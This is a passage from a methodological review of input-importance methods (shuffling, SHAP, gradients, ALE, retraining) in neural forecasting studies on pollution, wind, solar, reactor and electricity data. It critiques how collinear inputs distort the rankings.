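They also point out that collinear inputs lower each other's scores, because the model keeps most of the information when only one is shuffled. Their main example is four inputs that give the burnup gained on the last pass through each of four zones. They call the importance of these inputs low "as a group" and suggest condensing them into one, but they report no test of the group. Like the four temperature columns, these inputs could score low separately and high together. Shuffling them together would show, without retraining,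 how much the network uses them. Condensing them may still be sensible, since it loses only the differences between zones, and refitting the model with the condensed input could test this.

Other inputs in this model are arithmetically related. Power per ball is the total power divided by the number of fuel balls, and nine of the inputs count the discharged balls in successive burnup bands. Shuffling one of these counts produces a batch with too many or too few balls, so the high scores for the upper bands may partly reflect the network's response to impossible batches.

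### Choosing between overlapping satellite indices

*Explainable spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Nobin, 2026) forecasts fine-particle pollution in 12 cities in Bangladesh up to three days ahead. The model is a recurrent network that also passes information between cities, giving less weight to more distant ones. It takes 26 inputs over 21 days, including seven vegetation and surface indices from the same satellite images. Each image summarises eight days, and Nobin repeats its values until the next image.

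Nobin scores the inputs by shuffling, by SHAP, and by gradient times input. Four inputs are in the top five by all three methods: the Green Leaf Index, wind speed, air pressure and the cosine of the day of the year. Nobin treats this agreement as robust evidence that these inputs are important. However, all three scores come from the same trained networks. If those networks happened to learn to rely more on one of two overlapping indices, all three methods would tend to score that index higher.

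Two of the indices, GVMI and AFRI2100, come from the same two infrared bands, yet GVMI is in the top ten by every method and AFRI2100 by none. Nobin argues that the Green Leaf Index outranks the better-known NDVI because NDVI stops responding when vegetation is dense. That may be true, but an arbitrary division of credit between overlapping indices could produce the same ranking. Shuffling all seven indices together would show how much the networks rely on them as a group, and refitting with one index at a time would show whether the Green Leaf Index carries more information than NDVI.

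Shuffling the cosine of the day of the year raises the mean absolute error by 1.34 µg/m³, about 15% of the original error. This is the largest increase for any input, compared with 0.68 for the Green Leaf Index. Nobin attributes it to the overall seasonal structure that the cosine gives the model. The increase may also be large because the sine stays in place while the cosine is shuffled. The squares of a real date's sine and cosine add up to 1, but those of most shuffled pairs don't, so the networks receive dates that don't exist. Shuffling the sine and cosine together would remove this problem.

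The rankings also seem to omit past pollution, one of the 26 inputs. It appears in none of the top tens, and the reported correlations and p-values are consistent with a comparison of 25 inputs. If so, the Green Leaf Index can be called a dominant predictor only among the other 25. Past pollution probably matters a lot, since repeating the latest pollution reading as the forecast explains 51% of the variance.

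### A map of influence that the network inherits

Nobin also tests whether distance is a good guide to how cities affect each other. The test sets all inputs for one city to zero, which represents average conditions after standardisation, and records how much the next day's forecasts for the other cities change. The resulting influences correlate at 0.928 with the distance weights built into the network. Nobin regards this agreement as an independent outcome of training, because the training objective did not reward it.

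This doesn't follow, because the network can exchange information between cities only through the distance weights. At every step it mixes a city's own values with those of the others in proportion to these weights, so a nearby city would have more influence even if the learned weights were unhelpful. A useful comparison would be the same correlation in an untrained network with the same distance weights.

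The retraining tests in the study are better evidence. Removing the links between cities raised the error from 8.85 to 9.23 µg/m³, so the links help. Four other ways of building them, including one based on wind and one learned from the data, did not improve the root mean square error. Varying the range of the distance weights by a factor of four changed the mean absolute error by only 0.07. These results support having links between cities but give little evidence about their exact strength.

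Gradients suggested that the network hardly uses observations more than about ten days old. Another of Nobin's retraining tests supports this explanation, since the network explained 66.7% of the variance when refitted with a 10-day window and 66.6% with the 21-day window.

### Retraining as the "real" importance

In *Can we trust explainable artificial intelligence in wind power forecasting?* (2024), Liao, Fang and colleagues tested explanation methods on three neural networks and three tree-based models trained to forecast wind power a day ahead. They compared the importance scores from shuffling, SHAP and PDPs with the loss of accuracy after removing each input and retraining, which they call the "real" importance. They calculated the PDP score by averaging the absolute slope of the curve.

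Liao and colleagues' first data set has four inputs: forecast wind speed and direction at 10 m and 100 m. For all six models, all three methods ranked the inputs in the same order as retraining did, with the 100 m speed first and the 10 m speed last. Simple correlation with power output put the 10 m speed second, and Liao and colleagues take this as a sign that correlation is less reliable. But the two rankings measure different things, because the 10 m speed can be a good predictor on its own and still add almost nothing once the 100 m speed is known.

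On the second data set, the rank correlations with retraining fell to between 0 and 0.7, much weaker agreement than on the first. Liao and colleagues report similar patterns in the two data sets, and in both, shuffling had the smallest average errors for neural networks and SHAP had the smallest for trees. They list six inputs, but the comparison seems to cover five, because correlations of 0 and 0.7 are possible with five inputs and not with six. Even 0.7 is not strong evidence of agreement, since about 12% of random orderings of five inputs would reach that value or higher.

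Retraining measures the predictive information unique to an input, so the tests show only how well each method substitutes for retraining, not whether it describes the original model correctly.

They also show a PDP for a neural network in which power rises with the 100 m wind speed and then levels off, as it does in a real turbine. The shape is encouraging, but some points on the curve combine strong wind at 100 m with still air near the ground. If the network splits its weight between the 100 m and near-ground speeds, the curve also understates the effect of a windier day, when both speeds rise.

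### Credit that moves when inputs go

Khan and colleagues used retraining differently in their solar forecasts for Porto, to see whether the explanation would change. They measured the correlations among the sunlight inputs, removed four redundant inputs and fitted the model again. The error stayed almost the same, at 11.85% of the plant's capacity compared with 11.79% before. The table shows the importance of some inputs, in kW, before and after the removal.

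| Input | Shuffling, all inputs | SHAP, all inputs | SHAP, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast sunlight, hourly mean | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.03 |
| Sunlight under a cloudless sky | 0.25 | 0.55 | removed |
| Low cloud | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Height of the sun | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Without the cloudless-sky input, the height of the sun became the second most important input. The model needs a measure of how much sunlight is possible at each hour, and either input can provide it. Khan and colleagues conclude that the second-place ranking applies to one fitted model and not to the plant, and the test directly supports this.

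Khan and colleagues also refitted the model with all its inputs on five training periods of increasing length. The rankings barely changed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 and the same top three inputs each time. The rankings could be this stable even if the choice between correlated inputs were arbitrary, because the same kind of model may favor the same input each time and the training periods overlapped heavily. These results are for a boosted-tree model, and separately trained neural networks may divide importance among correlated inputs less consistently. They also trained a small neural network, which was the most accurate model in their comparison, but did not compute explanations for it.

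### Negative scores in air-quality mapping

Wang, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, turn a coarse pollution forecast for Europe into a map with cells of about 1 km. Their transformer network works on one moment at a time, so it isn't a forecaster, but its inputs also overlap, since building area, building volume and population all describe human settlement.

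Wang and colleagues scored the channels on one validation region by setting each to zero, by shuffling it across map patches, and by using gradients. The first two methods ranked the coarse forecast and the building channels highest. Population and a satellite measure of haze had slightly negative scores, meaning the error fell without their information. Wang and colleagues suggest that these channels may be noisy or redundant, or may match the station readings poorly.

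Redundancy alone would normally bring a score close to zero but not below it, so a negative score is more likely due to noise or chance in a small region. Only refitting the network without population could show whether it would perform better.

The gradient scores need a different caution. Wang and colleagues interpret them as showing which channels the network relies on, whether or not they reduce the error. But their formula uses the gradient of the squared error, not of the prediction. For a single station this is

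$$\frac{\partial (f-Y)^2}{\partial x_j}=2(f-Y)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

which is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right, however strongly it depends on the channel. The scores therefore mix reliance with the size of the error.

### ALE for French electricity load

*GraphToolbox* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) is a software package for building networks that forecast electricity load for the 12 regions of France and share information between regions. It offers ALE curves because weather and calendar inputs are highly collinear, which makes ALE more reliable than partial dependence. This reasoning is sound insofar as ALE avoids extrapolating far from the data, but ALE still describes a change in one input alone.

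The package also makes that change in one region alone. It moves one input there between the edges of a bin, keeps everything else as observed, and adds up the changes in the forecasts for all regions, which captures effects that pass from one region to another. The complete temperature curve therefore describes a warm spell confined to one region, but French regions usually warm and cool together. To find the response to a warm day across the country, an analyst would have to shift the temperatures of all 12 regions at once.

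The package by Campagne and colleagues can also draw the connections between regions on a map, using the network's attention weights or the effect of replacing one region's inputs. They report that on one graph the attention weights agreed only moderately with the measured effect of a neighbour, and they make no causal claim for any of these maps.

In the load comparison, 46 types of network had average percentage errors within 0.4 points of each other, and significance tests did not identify a best one. This is another reason for caution, because an ALE curve from one of these networks may not hold for the others.

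### Agreement between methods

Three of the studies allow a comparison of complete rankings. The runoff figures below are calculated from the published ranks, and the others are the authors' own.

| Study | Rankings compared | Inputs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saadatfar and colleagues | Shuffling and gradients | 17 | 0.43 |
| Saadatfar and colleagues | Shuffling and gate weights | 17 | −0.54 |
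| Saadatfar and colleagues | Gradients and gate weights | 17 | −0.20 |
| Nobin | Gradient × input and SHAP | 25 | 0.78 |
| Nobin | Gradient × input and shuffling | 25 | 0.59 |
| Liao and colleagues, first data set | Shuffling and retraining | 4 | 1.00 |
| Liao and colleagues, second data set | Shuffling and retraining | 5 | 0.10 to 0.70 |

These figures show that the choice of method can change the ranking a great deal, even with the same model and data. They don't show which ranking is right. Some of the disagreement is legitimate because the methods measure different things, so combining rankings doesn't necessarily improve them. Saadatfar and colleagues merge their three rankings into one that places the temperature of zone 3 fourth, although shuffling places it fourteenth.

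The next table shows which checks the authors of the six studies that rank inputs reported.

| Study | Correlations between inputs | Overlapping inputs tested together | Variation in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saadatfar and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Kolaja and colleagues | discussed, not measured | no | no |
| Nobin | no | no | over five reorderings |
| Liao and colleagues | no | no | no |
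| Khan and colleagues | yes | yes, by refitting | over five training periods |
| Wang and colleagues | no | no | over repeated reorderings |

The six studies were chosen because their inputs overlap, so they can't show how common these checks are in forecasting research. Variation across reorderings doesn't include differences between training runs or between test periods. Khan and colleagues are the only ones in the table to report all three checks, which required at most six extra model fits.
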